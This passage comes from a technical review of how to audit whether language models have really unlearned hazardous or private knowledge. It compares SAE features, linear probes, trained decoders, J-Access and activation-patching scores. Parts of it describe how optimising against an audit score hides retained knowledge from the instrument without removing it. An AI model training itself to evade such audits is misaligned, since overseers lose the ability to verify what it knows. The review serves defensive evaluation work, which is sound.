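B is independent of the other features, so it only adds noise to their outputs. Training reduces the loss by shrinking every part of $\mathbf{v}$ that affects those outputs, and leaves the rest unchanged.

Training on a retain set might weaken hazardous features in a language model in a similar way, but the assumption that features are independent is unlikely to hold, because hazardous virology overlaps with ordinary virology. Samanta and colleagues note that training can favour keeping part of a feature that correlates with other features. They do not claim that unlearning in language models follows the same dynamics.

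Another toy study, *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, uses a two-layer network whose weights researchers can read directly. It examines whether standard unlearning methods remove a concept or only suppress it, and how easily fine-tuning brings it back.

### A restoration test for language models

Jang and colleagues suggest extending their work to language models. An auditor who did so would need to make sure that the restored features don't supply the answers. Suppose the original model's features on the question "Which virus does the smallpox vaccine contain?" encode "vaccinia". Copying those features into the unlearned model could produce the right answer even if that model had lost the fact, much as relearning on the test answers would teach a model the answers instead of revealing what it had kept.

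To avoid this problem, the auditor could set each watched feature to the same value on every token of every question, using its average activation on forget-set text in the original model. A fixed boost to a virology feature can steer the unlearned model toward the topic, but it can't encode that the answer to one question is "vaccinia" and the answer to another is "measles". If accuracy rises across many different questions, the facts probably came from the unlearned model.

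The auditor would still need to rule out simpler explanations for the effect of boosting a feature. The boost may have changed the model's preference for a particular answer letter, so the test should present the options in several orders and include some questions that require written answers. Boosting random features with similar activity would show whether any disturbance of the same size has the same effect.

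Arditi and Chughtai's experiment on RMU, described earlier, has the same advantage because they removed the same direction on every prompt. A single direction can't hold the answers to hundreds of questions, so most of the recovered knowledge must still have been in the unlearned model.

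## Feature audits compared with linear probes

Ablation and restoration edit a model's activations, while a linear probe only reads them. A probe needs no dictionary, so it takes much less compute to look for residual knowledge in an unlearned model with a probe than with an SAE. An SAE is worth the extra compute only if its features reveal something that a probe would miss.

### Training a probe on an unlearned model

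Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, used probes in a very simple setting. Kaleem taught two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B-Base, the birth cities of 108 invented people, then tried to make them forget 48 of those people. There were 12 possible cities, so guessing gives 8.3 per cent accuracy. The probing works like this:

1. Feed the unlearned model prompts that end just before the city, such as "was born in the city of" after a name, and record the activation vector at the last token of one layer. The model's weights stay fixed.
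2. Label each vector with the city the model originally learned for that person.
3. Train a linear classifier to predict the label from the vector.
4. Test the classifier on people whose prompts it has not seen.

For a label with two values, the classifier is

$$p(\text{label}=1\mid\mathbf{x})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+b)}}.$$

Training chooses the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the bias $b$ that make the correct labels most probable, usually with a penalty on the length of $\mathbf{w}$. With 12 cities, the probe has one weight vector for each city and picks the city with the highest score.

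In step 4, a random split would put the same person in both the training and the test data, because each person appears in several prompts. The probe could then memorise that a certain name goes with Paris, even if the model no longer stores the fact. Kaleem split the data by person, so the probe had to learn how activations differ between Paris and Cairo from prompts about other people.

Held-out accuracy above chance shows that a linear classifier can read some information about the label from the probed layer. It doesn't show that the model uses this information, or that the information came from the forget set. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) reports that probes on image classifiers still recognise a forgotten class at a high rate after unlearning has cut the classifier's own accuracy on that class to nearly zero. But probes also achieve substantial accuracy on a retain-only model,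 which was not trained on that class. A model trained on dogs and horses has features for fur and legs, and a probe can use those to identify cats.

Linear probes can also give misleading scores on facts a model never learned. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data. On the 7-billion-parameter model, linear probes scored 80 and 83 out of 100 on two sets of questions about training documents, and 61 and 64 on questions about events after the model's release. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the scores for later events were close to 50, which suggests that 50 is the chance level, but one of these scores rose to 70 when the prompt included five worked examples. The model can't have known about these events, so the probe must have used something else, perhaps the wording of the questions.

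Ye and colleagues tested models that had not undergone unlearning on rare facts from the training data, and found a probe score of 84 but only 54 per cent correct answers. A probe that does better than a model's own answers is therefore weak evidence of suppression unless the gap is larger than it was before unlearning.

Very low probe accuracy can mislead too. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) describes a probe that gets almost every label wrong after attempted erasure. If a binary probe is right only 5 per cent of the time, reversing its answers makes it right 95 per cent of the time, so the two classes are still easy to separate. The paper recommends reporting $\max(\text{acc},\,1-\text{acc})$ instead of raw accuracy.

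### A fitted instrument and a fixed one

An auditor trains a linear probe to answer one question, whereas a sparse autoencoder's features are fixed before the audit begins, so the two methods have opposite weaknesses. Suppose an auditor has 300 statements about the forgotten topic, half true and half false, and records an activation vector of 4,096 numbers for each.

The probe can overfit. If the auditor replaced "true" and "false" with random labels, a probe could still match all 300 labels in its training data. Fitting them means solving 300 equations, $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}_t=y_t$, with 4,096 adjustable weights, and a solution exists whenever the 300 vectors are linearly independent. Perfect training accuracy is therefore no evidence of what information the model retains. On 100 new statements with random labels, the same probe would get about 50 right, and its chance of getting 60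 or more is 2.8 per cent.

A single feature can't fit random labels in this way. If the auditor can adjust only the activation threshold for counting a statement as true, there are about 300 ways to divide the statements, or 600 if the auditor can also swap the two sides, compared with $2^{300}$ possible sets of labels. Searching a large dictionary for the best feature produces some chance matches, as described earlier, but none is likely to be close to perfect.

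The risk with the feature is that the dictionary may split the knowledge among many features. Suppose the difference between true and false statements is spread over 25 features. Each one's reading is on average $\delta=1$ higher for true statements, with independent, normally distributed noise of standard deviation $\sigma=2$. A classifier that adds up $k$ of these features has an accuracy of

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{k}\,\delta}{2\sigma}\right),$$

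where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. One feature gives 60 per cent, five give 71 per cent, and all 25 give 89 per cent. A probe with enough training data would find the combination of all 25. An auditor who checked the features one at a time would see 25 weak signals and might dismiss them all.

The probe has another advantage after unlearning, because the auditor can train it on the unlearned model's own activations. Suppose unlearning adds the same vector $c\mathbf{u}$ to every activation, as RMU roughly does on forget-set text. A new probe can compensate by changing its bias:

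$$\mathbf{w}\cdot(\mathbf{x}+c\mathbf{u})+b=\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+(b+c\,\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{u}).$$

A fixed dictionary can't adjust in this way, so the same vector can cause false silence.

But a probe can only find an answer that the model has computed. If the added vector stops later layers from retrieving the answer, the probe cannot find it, even if the weights still store it. This could explain why probes found so little after RMU in the WMDP study, while Arditi and Chughtai recovered much of the lost accuracy by deleting a single direction.

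Training a probe also requires the auditor to know the answers. For hazardous knowledge, someone must write out the dangerous facts and label them, and a probe trained on one set of facts may be little use for detecting another. A dictionary requires only text about the topic, and its features can point to something the auditor didn't think to test.

### Head-to-head tests on ordinary models

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared the two approaches on 113 classification datasets, with tasks such as recognising front-page headlines, happy tweets and ungrammatical sentences. They used public SAEs for Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B and read the activations at the last token of each text. Their SAE probes were linear classifiers trained on 16 or 128 features. The competing methods used the raw activations and included logistic regression, nearest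 neighbours and small neural networks.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding SAE probes to a practitioner's existing methods would improve the final test score. For each dataset, their hypothetical practitioner used the method with the best validation score. This avoided the unfair advantage SAEs would have gained if the researchers had tried many of them and reported the best test result. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly.

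SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement when training examples were scarce, when one class was rare or when some labels were wrong. They did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts. SAEs had been expected to help more in these difficult conditions.

Feature 122774 of a Gemma Scope dictionary identified English sentences containing "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99. On French translations, the AUROC fell to 0.64 because the feature did not fire on the French phrase. If a hazard feature were similarly limited to English, its inactivity after unlearning would not show whether the model could still give the hazardous answer in French.

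Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published similar negative results in 2025. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The 4,046 training examples combined harmful requests from HarmBench with harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The 3,850 examples in the hardest test came from other datasets and used jailbreak techniques that were not in the training data.

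An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of about 0.999 even on this hardest test. The best single SAE feature did clearly worse, even on the training data. Classifiers with five or more features came close to the linear probe on familiar kinds of text but did noticeably worse on the hardest test. Smith and colleagues had predicted that these classifiers would do better there than the linear probe, because a few meaningful features should pick up fewer accidental patterns than thousands of raw numbers.

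Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap. Some of the rest came from information the SAE fails to reproduce. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the raw activation, the probe's AUROC fell by 0.0018 on familiar text and by 0.048 on the hardest test.

### Replies to the negative results

Smith and colleagues offer several explanations that are less damaging to SAEs. Harmful intent may be a vague category that doesn't correspond to any small set of the model's concepts, so even a perfect dictionary would need many features to represent it. The dictionary may also lack some relevant directions, which better training could fix. Kantamneni and colleagues similarly accept that even a model's true features might offer only a small advantage over ordinary probing.

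SAE features also helped the linear probes. While checking their data, Smith and colleagues noticed that a feature for question marks separated the harmless requests from the harmful ones, because only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and other accidental differences before training the final probes. Otherwise, the linear probes might have relied on those differences and done worse on new data.

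Kantamneni and colleagues found that ordinary probes can reveal such problems too. One SAE feature distinguished human writing from ChatGPT's mainly by punctuation. When they ran an ordinary probe for the same task over 2.8 million tokens of general text, it also responded most strongly to punctuation.

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes in detecting misuse of biology. They used each feature's highest activation over the whole prompt, which helps when the evidence is spread over many tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues tried the same approach on 60 of their datasets. The share on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent, but fell to 8.7 per cent when the ordinary probes could also combine information from several tokens. The team's post about the project, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, describes this as a repeated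 pattern in which promising SAE results disappeared once the team found a strong enough baseline.

One result favours SAE features over probes. Kantamneni and colleagues estimated that about a quarter of the labels were wrong in a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. On the mislabelled sentences, a single SAE feature for ungrammatical text was more accurate than logistic regression. Probes trained on the faulty labels partly learn to repeat the errors, whereas the SAE feature was learned without those labels. An auditor with unreliable labels may therefore do better with a feature, if the SAE's dictionary has a suitable one.

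Korznikov and colleagues (2026) still describe a growing number of negative results for SAEs in practical tasks. In their synthetic test, described earlier, most of the SAEs they trained recovered fewer than a tenth of the known directions, which may help explain those results.

None of these comparisons involved unlearning, and most tasks concerned broad properties of a text rather than specific facts. The comparisons suggest that an auditor with good labels and enough examples is less likely to miss residual knowledge with a probe than with a few SAE features. They don't measure how well either method explains what it detects.

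### A middle course

K-sparse probing combines the two instruments by training a linear classifier on only $k$ SAE features. Karvonen and colleagues use it in SAEBench to test whether an SAE represents a concept with one or a few features. For each feature, they compare the average activation on examples with the concept, $\bar f_i^{+}$, and without it, $\bar f_i^{-}$. They keep the $k$ features with the largest differences,

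$$S_k=\operatorname{top}_k\,\big|\bar f_i^{+}-\bar f_i^{-}\big|,$$

and train the classifier on those features alone. SAEBench uses $k=1$, 2 and 5. Smith and colleagues tried values up to 50 and also selected features with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, which gave similar results.

The most useful result for an audit is how accuracy changes with $k$. If a single feature in the original model identifies true statements about the topic nearly as well as a full probe does, the auditor has a good feature to watch. If accuracy keeps rising up to $k=25$, as in the earlier example, the dictionary has split the knowledge across many features, and checking whether one or two of them persist would reveal little.

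The auditor can then keep the same $k$ features and train new weights on the unlearned model, which allows for changes in how strongly each feature carries the information. A high score is also easier to explain than an ordinary probe's, because the auditor can look up the features with the largest weights. If those features respond to sentence length or punctuation, the score is not evidence of knowledge.

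A $k$-sparse probe still needs labelled examples, and it can't use information that the dictionary doesn't capture. If RMU's added vector keeps all $k$ features from activating on any statement, the probe performs at chance, though a full probe on the same activations might still succeed. A large difference between the two scores would therefore indicate that the dictionary misses information in the activations.

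### Early probe results after unlearning

In 2024, Li and colleagues used linear probes to predict which of the four answers to each WMDP question was correct, and the results seemed to show that RMU had removed the hazardous knowledge.

However, choosing the right letter is a narrow test. Unlearning could disrupt the information about A, B, C and D in the activations at one position and still leave the model enough information to write out the answer.

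Evidence from image models is also mixed. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) trained linear probes on a small image classifier after seven unlearning methods. A probe on the original model recognised the class to be forgotten 98.2 per cent of the time. Several methods reduced the classifier's accuracy on that class to zero but left the class easy for a probe to recognise. After SCRUB, probe accuracy was close to that of a retrained model, but other measurements showed that the activations were arranged quite differently. Similar probe accuracy therefore doesn't mean that unlearning has reproduced the retrained model.

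### Trained decoders and hidden-state leakage

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, replaced the linear probe with a trained decoder that writes answers in free text. The decoder is a copy of the unlearned model's output layer, which turns an activation vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The researchers attached a decoder to each layer in turn, trained it on 80 per cent of the forget-set questions and answers, and used the other 20 per cent to test whether it could write the correct answers from that layer's activations.

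Although both are linear maps, a trained decoder is a stronger test than an ordinary linear probe. It can produce any answer, one token at a time, instead of choosing among a few labels. It also has far more weights. With activation vectors of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the decoder has about 131 million weights, while a two-label probe has 4,097, including its bias.

The study covered three benchmarks:

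| Benchmark | Model | Unlearning methods | Test of the decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, 400 questions about 20 authors | Llama 3.2 1B | NPO, SimNPO, RMU | Does the answer imply the correct one? |
| MUSE-News, BBC articles and questions about them | Llama 2 7B | GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO, SURE, SAM | Overlap with the article or the correct answer |
| WMDP biology, rewritten as open questions | Zephyr-7B | GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO, RMU | Rating from 1 to 4 by a language model |

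GradDiff combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set. SimNPO is a version of NPO that doesn't compare the model being trained with the original model. SURE and SAM are designed to make unlearning harder to undo.

On all three benchmarks, decoders on intermediate layers generally recovered more of the target information than the models gave in their own answers. For example, when asked in which year the entertainer Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish, the NPO model answered 2004, but a decoder on its layer 28, close to the end of the network, gave the correct answer, 2005.

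The results for RMU differ most from the earlier ones. RMU had done well under linear probes, and it reduced accuracy on the multiple-choice biology questions more than NPO or SimNPO did. But the trained decoders recovered substantially more information from its activations than from those of the other two methods. Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that linear probes with only four answers can miss residual knowledge. They show the scores for individual layers only in charts, so the sizes of these differences are hard to compare precisely.

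Some of the models had also forgotten less than the study's conclusions suggest. On MUSE-News, NPO cut the score for word-for-word recall of the articles from 56.3 to 0.3, but the score on factual questions only fell from 63.7 to 41.3. On TOFU, the original model gave acceptable answers to just 26.7 per cent of the forget-set questions, and the NPO model still did so for 18.6 per cent. Finding information in a model's activations is not surprising when the model still often includes that information in its answers.

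A more serious weakness is that Reisizadeh and colleagues report no retain-only model for comparison. Their split leaves about 320 TOFU questions for training and 80 for testing, and they don't mention keeping each author's questions together. If the decoder learned from the training questions that an author writes romance novels set in Chile, it might guess that author's genre or home country correctly on the test questions. Training the same decoder on a model that had never seen these authors would show how often this happens. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the recovered information the unlearned model had kept.

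The study also gives a theoretical argument that a model's last layer could hold knowledge that doesn't affect its answers. If moving an activation in some direction $\mathbf{v}$ raises every token's score by the same amount, the output probabilities don't change. For example, token scores of $(2,1,0)$ and $(7,6,5)$ give identical probabilities. Information stored along $\mathbf{v}$ therefore has no effect on the answer, even though it is present in the activation. The argument doesn't show that NPO or RMU works this way.

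The accompanying theorem adds little to this argument. It bounds how much information the output gives about the sensitive answer once the prompt is known. But here the prompt already determines the activation, so the bounded quantity is zero for every model, including one that outputs the answer.

Reisizadeh and colleagues also propose an unlearning method, PARS, that trains a model to resist such decoders. They claim perfect forgetting on TOFU in their introduction, but their results table lists a score of 13.0, compared with 15.6 for the next best method. Because PARS training directly rewards a low decoder score, auditors should test a PARS model with something other than these decoders, just as they should test a CRISP model with something other than SAE features.

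### Probes checked against known cases

Kaleem's experiment includes a model never taught about the 48 people, a comparison the decoder study lacks. It also includes models that certainly still hold the facts. Kaleem made these by running NPO with the lower layers frozen, so the activations there stayed identical to the original model's and only the upper layers could suppress the answers.

For each person, Kaleem compared scores from these suppressed models with scores from the never-taught one. The models' answers barely separated the two (AUROC 0.51 to 0.58). Probes at the last layer separated them well (AUROC 0.81 to 0.89), so in this setting linear probes can detect knowledge that a model no longer expresses.

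The results were very different for ordinary NPO, which could change every layer, and for RMU, which trained only parts of three layers. On Qwen3, probe accuracy was 11 to 17 per cent after NPO and 10 per cent after RMU, compared with 10 per cent for the never-taught model. By this test, both methods had removed the birth cities, but the unlearned models relearned the facts much faster than the never-taught one, so some information that helped them relearn probably remained in their weights. Kaleem points out that chance-level probe accuracy is not enough to establish removal.

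The probes may also have missed weak signals because they had few examples. Kaleem trained each probe on about three-quarters of the 48 people, or about three per city. The logit lens, which needs no training, found a partial trace of the correct cities in the middle layers of the RMU model. Its AUROC against the never-taught model was 0.76, compared with 0.54 for a probe.

The results come from small models and simple facts, and NPO made Qwen3 forget enough only after Kaleem relaxed the limit on damage to general ability. They don't directly contradict the decoder study, because the models, facts and readouts all differ. But they show how much the conclusion can depend on comparing against a model that was never taught the facts.

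### The comparison nobody has published

No published study appears to have used both SAE features and linear probes on the same unlearned language models. Yamashita and colleagues came closest, but their second test, the attribute rate, did not use a trained probe.

SAEs and linear probes can be ranked only indirectly for auditing unlearned models. Kantamneni et al. and Smith et al. compared them on ordinary models, while Kaleem and Reisizadeh et al. tested unlearned models without SAEs. Combining these results assumes that unlearning affects both methods about equally, which may not be true. RMU's added vector should harm a fixed SAE dictionary more than a newly trained probe, while a shortage of labelled facts harms only the probe.

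Kaleem's models are small enough that comparing the two methods directly is practical, but a public SAE dictionary for GPT-2 is unlikely to have features for invented people. The experimenter would need to train an SAE on text about those people or use well-known facts instead, and a model that was never taught well-known facts is much harder to obtain.

| Instrument | What it needs | What it detects | What it misses | What it can explain |
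|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | A dictionary for the model and layer, with forget-set and retain-set text | Topics and concepts that have their own features, including ones the auditor didn't expect | Knowledge without a feature, split among many features or left in the reconstruction error | Which concepts are active on which tokens, if the labels are accurate |
| k-sparse probe | A dictionary and labelled examples | Information that a few features carry together | Anything the dictionary fails to represent | Which features carry the information, and how much each contributes |
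| Linear probe | Labelled examples, a held-out test and preferably a retain-only model | Information about the chosen label that a linear classifier can read | Questions nobody asked, nonlinear patterns and facts the model stores but doesn't retrieve | Very little, because its direction has no description |
| Trained decoder | Questions with written answers, a decoder for each layer and preferably a retain-only model | Answers it can write out from the activations | Facts that the prompt doesn't bring into the activations | What the answer is, but not whether it came from the model or from the decoder's training |

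## Checking audit scores against reference models and relearning

Any single audit score from an unlearned model is hard to interpret without knowing what score to expect once the knowledge is gone. It also matters whether a high score has practical consequences, such as the knowledge coming back after a little fine-tuning. Researchers have checked other internal scores on both points, but apparently not SAE feature persistence.

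### Two anchors for persistence

Ordinary persistence has silence as its zero point, but word and topic features should stay active even after perfect unlearning. A retain-only model gives a better lower anchor. If $a$ is a feature's activity on the same forget-set text in each model, then

$$P_{\text{norm}}=\frac{a_{\text{unl}}-a_{\text{ret}}}{a_{\text{orig}}-a_{\text{ret}}}.$$

A value of 1 still means the feature is as active as in the original model, but 0 now means it is as active as in a model never trained on the forget set.

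In an invented example, a feature's firing rate is 0.60 in the original model, 0.20 in the retain-only model and 0.30 in the unlearned model. Ordinary persistence is 0.30/0.60, or 0.5. Normalized persistence is (0.30 − 0.20)/(0.60 − 0.20), or 0.25. Perfect removal would leave an ordinary persistence of 0.20/0.60, or about 0.33, which an auditor could easily mistake for residual knowledge.

The normalized score becomes unstable when the anchors are close together. If the original rate were 0.25 instead of 0.60, an error of 0.02 in the unlearned model's rate would change the score by 0.4 instead of 0.05. The auditor should drop such features, since the forget set made little difference to them. A negative score means the feature is less active in the unlearned model than in the retain-only model, which may mean unlearning damaged knowledge it should have kept. Negative and positive scores would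 partly cancel out in an average, hiding both this damage and any incomplete unlearning.

Normalizing a single feature's readings doesn't change how unlearning methods rank, because it shifts and rescales every method's reading in the same way. An auditor can therefore compare two methods on that feature without a retain-only model, but can't tell whether the better one has left more activity than it should.

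### Finding a reference model

A retain-only model is easy to make for TOFU but usually doesn't exist for WMDP and other knowledge learned in pretraining. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues, 2026) describes pretraining a model without the target concept as prohibitively expensive.

For hazardous biology, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) now provides a possible substitute. The team pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list drawn from WMDP's biology papers, which was about 8 per cent of the main pretraining documents. The filtered models scored at chance on WMDP biology questions when they had to judge each answer without seeing the other options, and the filtering caused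 no apparent loss of general knowledge.

The models are public, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest using them to study unlearning and interpretability. An auditor could unlearn hazardous biology from the unfiltered model and use a filtered one as the lower anchor. There are several difficulties:

- The filter deliberately removed too much rather than too little. If harmless biology went too, the filtered model's features may be less active than a true retain-only model's. In the illustration, lowering that anchor from 0.20 to 0.10 would raise normalized persistence from 0.25 to 0.40.
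- Separate pretraining runs probably don't produce matching activation directions, so an SAE trained on one model may not be able to read the other. The auditor might need a crosscoder. TOFU avoids most of this problem because both reference models can start from the same pretrained weights.
- The unfiltered model is fairly weak. O'Brien and colleagues stopped scaling up its training once it reached 50 per cent on the WMDP biology questions.

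The filtered models could also answer questions about hazardous biology when the prompt included a paper's abstract that contained the answer. So a model can process hazardous text without having stored the knowledge in it. An auditor who feeds whole papers to a filtered model should expect some of the relevant features to fire.

### Why relearning can test an audit

If an internal score measures residual knowledge, models with higher scores should recover more of that knowledge when fine-tuned. The fine-tuning data must not supply the answers, so researchers can train on some forgotten facts and test on others, or train on unrelated text.

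O'Brien and colleagues tried the second approach with Wikipedia articles (WikiText). They compared filtered models with models protected by circuit breaking, which fine-tunes a model to scramble its activations on hazardous text. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores didn't improve. Since the filtered models didn't learn the hazardous knowledge from the same articles, the circuit-broken models must already have held it. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on hazardous biology papers, which gives an idea of how slowly a model without the knowledge acquires it.

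It is less obvious why training on some facts should bring back others. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, analyse a simple case in which fine-tuning changes only a model's last layer. Let $\phi(x)$ be the activation vector that the last layer receives for input $x$. One training step on example $x_i$ changes the output for another example $x_j$ by

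$$-\eta\,\big(\phi(x_j)\cdot\phi(x_i)\big)\,\mathbf{g}_i,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\mathbf{g}_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output for $x_i$.

Suppose two unlearned models both refuse to answer the same two questions. In model A, both questions produce the activation vector $(1,0)$. In model B, the first produces $(1,0)$ and the second $(0,1)$. A training step that makes the models more willing to answer the first question also makes model A more willing to answer the second, but doesn't affect model B's response to it. The models gave identical answers before fine-tuning, so only their activations could have revealed this difference. This is a good theoretical reason to expect internal measurements to help predict relearning, although the example holds earlier layers fixed and real fine-tuning usually changes them too.

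Dolgova and colleagues tested the idea on image classifiers after eight unlearning methods. Their features were the main patterns of variation in a model's activations across a set of images, not SAE features. For each model, they trained a new last layer on the retain set and half of the forget set, then measured accuracy on the whole forget set. The more a method's features differed from those of retrained models, the more its accuracy differed from theirs, though its accuracy could be higher or lower. For one method, SalUn, adding the missing features and deleting the extra ones brought accuracy closer to that of the retrained models. Adding random features along with the same deletions helped less.

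They also found that retraining produces features the original model lacked. An audit that tracks only the original model's hazard features can't detect whether the new features are missing.

### J-Access

*Measure, Don't Optimize* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains the most developed validation of an internal audit for language models. Its score, J-Access, decodes activations into words without using an SAE and checks whether any of those words are tied to the forgotten knowledge.

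The decoding method, the Jacobian lens, resembles the logit lens but allows for the layers in between. For an activation vector $\mathbf{h}_\ell$ at layer $\ell$, it computes

$$\mathbf{z}_\ell=W_U\,\text{Norm}(J_\ell\,\mathbf{h}_\ell),\qquad J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \mathbf{h}_T}{\partial \mathbf{h}_\ell}\right].$$

The matrix $J_\ell$ is the average effect of a small change at layer $\ell$ on a later layer $T$, measured on general text. Norm is the model's usual rescaling step, and $W_U$ turns the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The audit then works as follows:

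1. Ask a question that points to a forgotten author without containing the answer.
2. Skip the question if the model's reply includes any of the target words, because ordinary tests already catch such cases.
3. Decode the activations at a range of middle and late layers. Count the knowledge as accessible if a target word is among the ten highest-scoring tokens at any of these layers and the chosen positions.
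4. Calculate the share of questions with accessible knowledge, and normalize it between the original and retain-only models with the same formula as $P_{\text{norm}}$.

Song and colleagues applied this to 398 public models that had undergone unlearning on TOFU with one of eight methods. Of these, 85 per cent had more accessible knowledge than the retain-only model, and for 73 per cent the difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The median score was 0.69, so the typical model had closed less than a third of the gap between the original and retain-only models. Medians by method ranged from 0.00 for NPO to 1.00 for IdkNLL, which trains a model to answer "I don't know".

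The target words for these figures were the author's name and parts of it. A high score therefore means the model still connects the question with the right person, not that it holds a particular fact. A second version of the score also counts words from the answer.

### Can J-Access predict relearning?

Song and colleagues fine-tuned a sample of the models on questions about some forgotten authors, then tested them on questions about other forgotten authors. An answer counted as revived if its overlap with the correct answer rose from below half of the original model's level to at least half. They gave the retain-only model the same fine-tuning and subtracted its revival rate from each unlearned model's rate to get the excess revival in percentage points.

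These were the rank correlations between J-Access before fine-tuning and excess revival afterwards:

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| All models in the sample | +0.35 |
| Controlling for the quality of forgetting and general ability | +0.33 |
| Within each method, then pooled | +0.45 |
| Within each method, counting words from the answer | +0.71 |
| Only models that had passed a test of forgetting | +0.18 |

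J-Access also had a correlation of −0.70 with the number of training steps needed for recovery, so models with higher scores tended to recover faster. The weak result in the last row is a concern because developers are most likely to release models that have passed the usual tests, and J-Access is least informative about how those models differ.

The score also couldn't predict which facts would return, with an AUROC of 0.504 on individual questions, about chance. The probability a model gave to the correct answer before fine-tuning did slightly better, at 0.582, and adding J-Access to the other predictors improved them by only 0.0002. Song and colleagues suggest that unlearning blocks a retrieval pathway that many facts share, and that training on a few authors reopens it. Which facts come back would then depend on what happens during that training. On this view, an auditor could use an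 internal score to estimate a model's overall risk but not to certify that a particular dangerous fact is gone.

### Training against the score

Song and colleagues then added a penalty on accessible knowledge to an unlearning objective. Compared with no penalty, the strongest penalty lowered J-Access from 0.67 to 0.55 but raised the revival rate from 0.283 to 0.387. Training with the penalty hid knowledge from the lens without making the models more resistant to relearning.

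The experiment used only three training seeds per setting, and general ability also fell, from 0.53 to 0.47 on TOFU's scale. Still, it demonstrates a risk that has so far only been inferred for SAE-based methods such as CRISP (Ashuach et al.).

Low J-Access was a better sign of a low revival rate when training hadn't targeted J-Access. One model unlearned with GradDiff had a J-Access of 0.09 and a revival rate of 0.025, while another had 0.62 and 0.800. But the unpenalized model above had a slightly higher J-Access than the second GradDiff model and a much lower revival rate. Comparing J-Access between unlearning methods is therefore less reliable than comparing it within one method.

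### The Unlearning Depth Score

A different score tests whether the original model can still use the unlearned model's activations. In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) run the original model on a question and its correct answer, but replace its activations at one layer with those of another model. If the replacements lack the relevant knowledge, the correct answer becomes less probable.

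Let $\Delta_\ell^{\text{ret}}$ be the average drop in the log-probability of the answer's tokens when the replacements at layer $\ell$ come from the retain-only model, and $\Delta_\ell^{\text{unl}}$ the drop when they come from the unlearned model. The Unlearning Depth Score for one question is

$$\text{UDS}=\frac{\sum_{\ell}\Delta_\ell^{\text{ret}}\;\text{clip}\!\left(\Delta_\ell^{\text{unl}}/\Delta_\ell^{\text{ret}},\,0,\,1\right)}{\sum_{\ell}\Delta_\ell^{\text{ret}}}.$$

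The sums include only layers where $\Delta_\ell^{\text{ret}}$ is above 0.05. The scale is the reverse of J-Access, with 0 for intact knowledge and 1 for knowledge erased to the retain-only level. For example, for one question with the answer "historical fiction", the drops at layer 13 were 1.299 for the retain-only model and 0.299 for the unlearned model, a ratio of 0.23.

On that question, a score based on the logit lens suggested that most of the knowledge was gone (0.801), while the UDS was only 0.209. Lee and colleagues explain that unlearning can change the form of the activations so that a fixed decoder can no longer extract the knowledge, even though the original model's later layers still can. A fixed SAE dictionary has the same weakness. Activation patching may also have trouble with RMU, because it would pass RMU's large added vector to the original model's later layers.

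Lee and colleagues validated the score on TOFU with Llama 3.2 1B. It separated 30 models trained on the forget set from 30 trained without it, with an AUROC of 0.971 and a best threshold of 0.77. It also gave sensible intermediate values, such as 0.496 for a model trained on only half of the forget set. Ranking 150 unlearned models by the average drop alone, without the retain-only model, gave nearly the same order (correlation 0.994), so the retain-only model was mainly useful for giving the score a meaningful scale.

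They also fine-tuned the unlearned models for one pass over the forget set, to check whether the score stayed stable rather than whether it predicted recovery. They argue that a stable score could replace resource-intensive relearning tests. Comparing the score directly with recovery, as Song and colleagues did for J-Access, would provide stronger evidence.

### Do the two scores agree?

Song and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.72 between J-Access and the UDS. The negative sign means agreement, since the scales run in opposite directions. This is reassuring because the scores work so differently, but it leaves room for disagreement about individual methods:

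| Method | Significantly above retain-only level (J-Access) | Median J-Access | UDS of one selected model |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 26% | 0.00 | 0.619 |
| IdkDPO | 78% | 0.59 | 0.686 |
| GradDiff | 68% | 0.62 | 0.515 |
| SimNPO | 88% | 0.62 | 0.739 |
| AltPO | 67% | 0.75 | 0.816 |
| RMU | 67% | 0.88 | 0.667 |
| UNDIAL | 96% | 0.88 | 0.871 |
| IdkNLL | 100% | 1.00 | 0.251 |

Both scores suggest that IdkNLL leaves most of the knowledge in place. They seem to conflict on UNDIAL and NPO. UNDIAL has a high median J-Access but also the highest UDS in the table, while NPO has a median J-Access at the retain-only level but a UDS below the 0.77 cut-off. The columns aren't fully comparable, because Lee and colleagues chose the best version of each method by combining tests of memorisation, privacy and general ability, while the J-Access figures cover every version.

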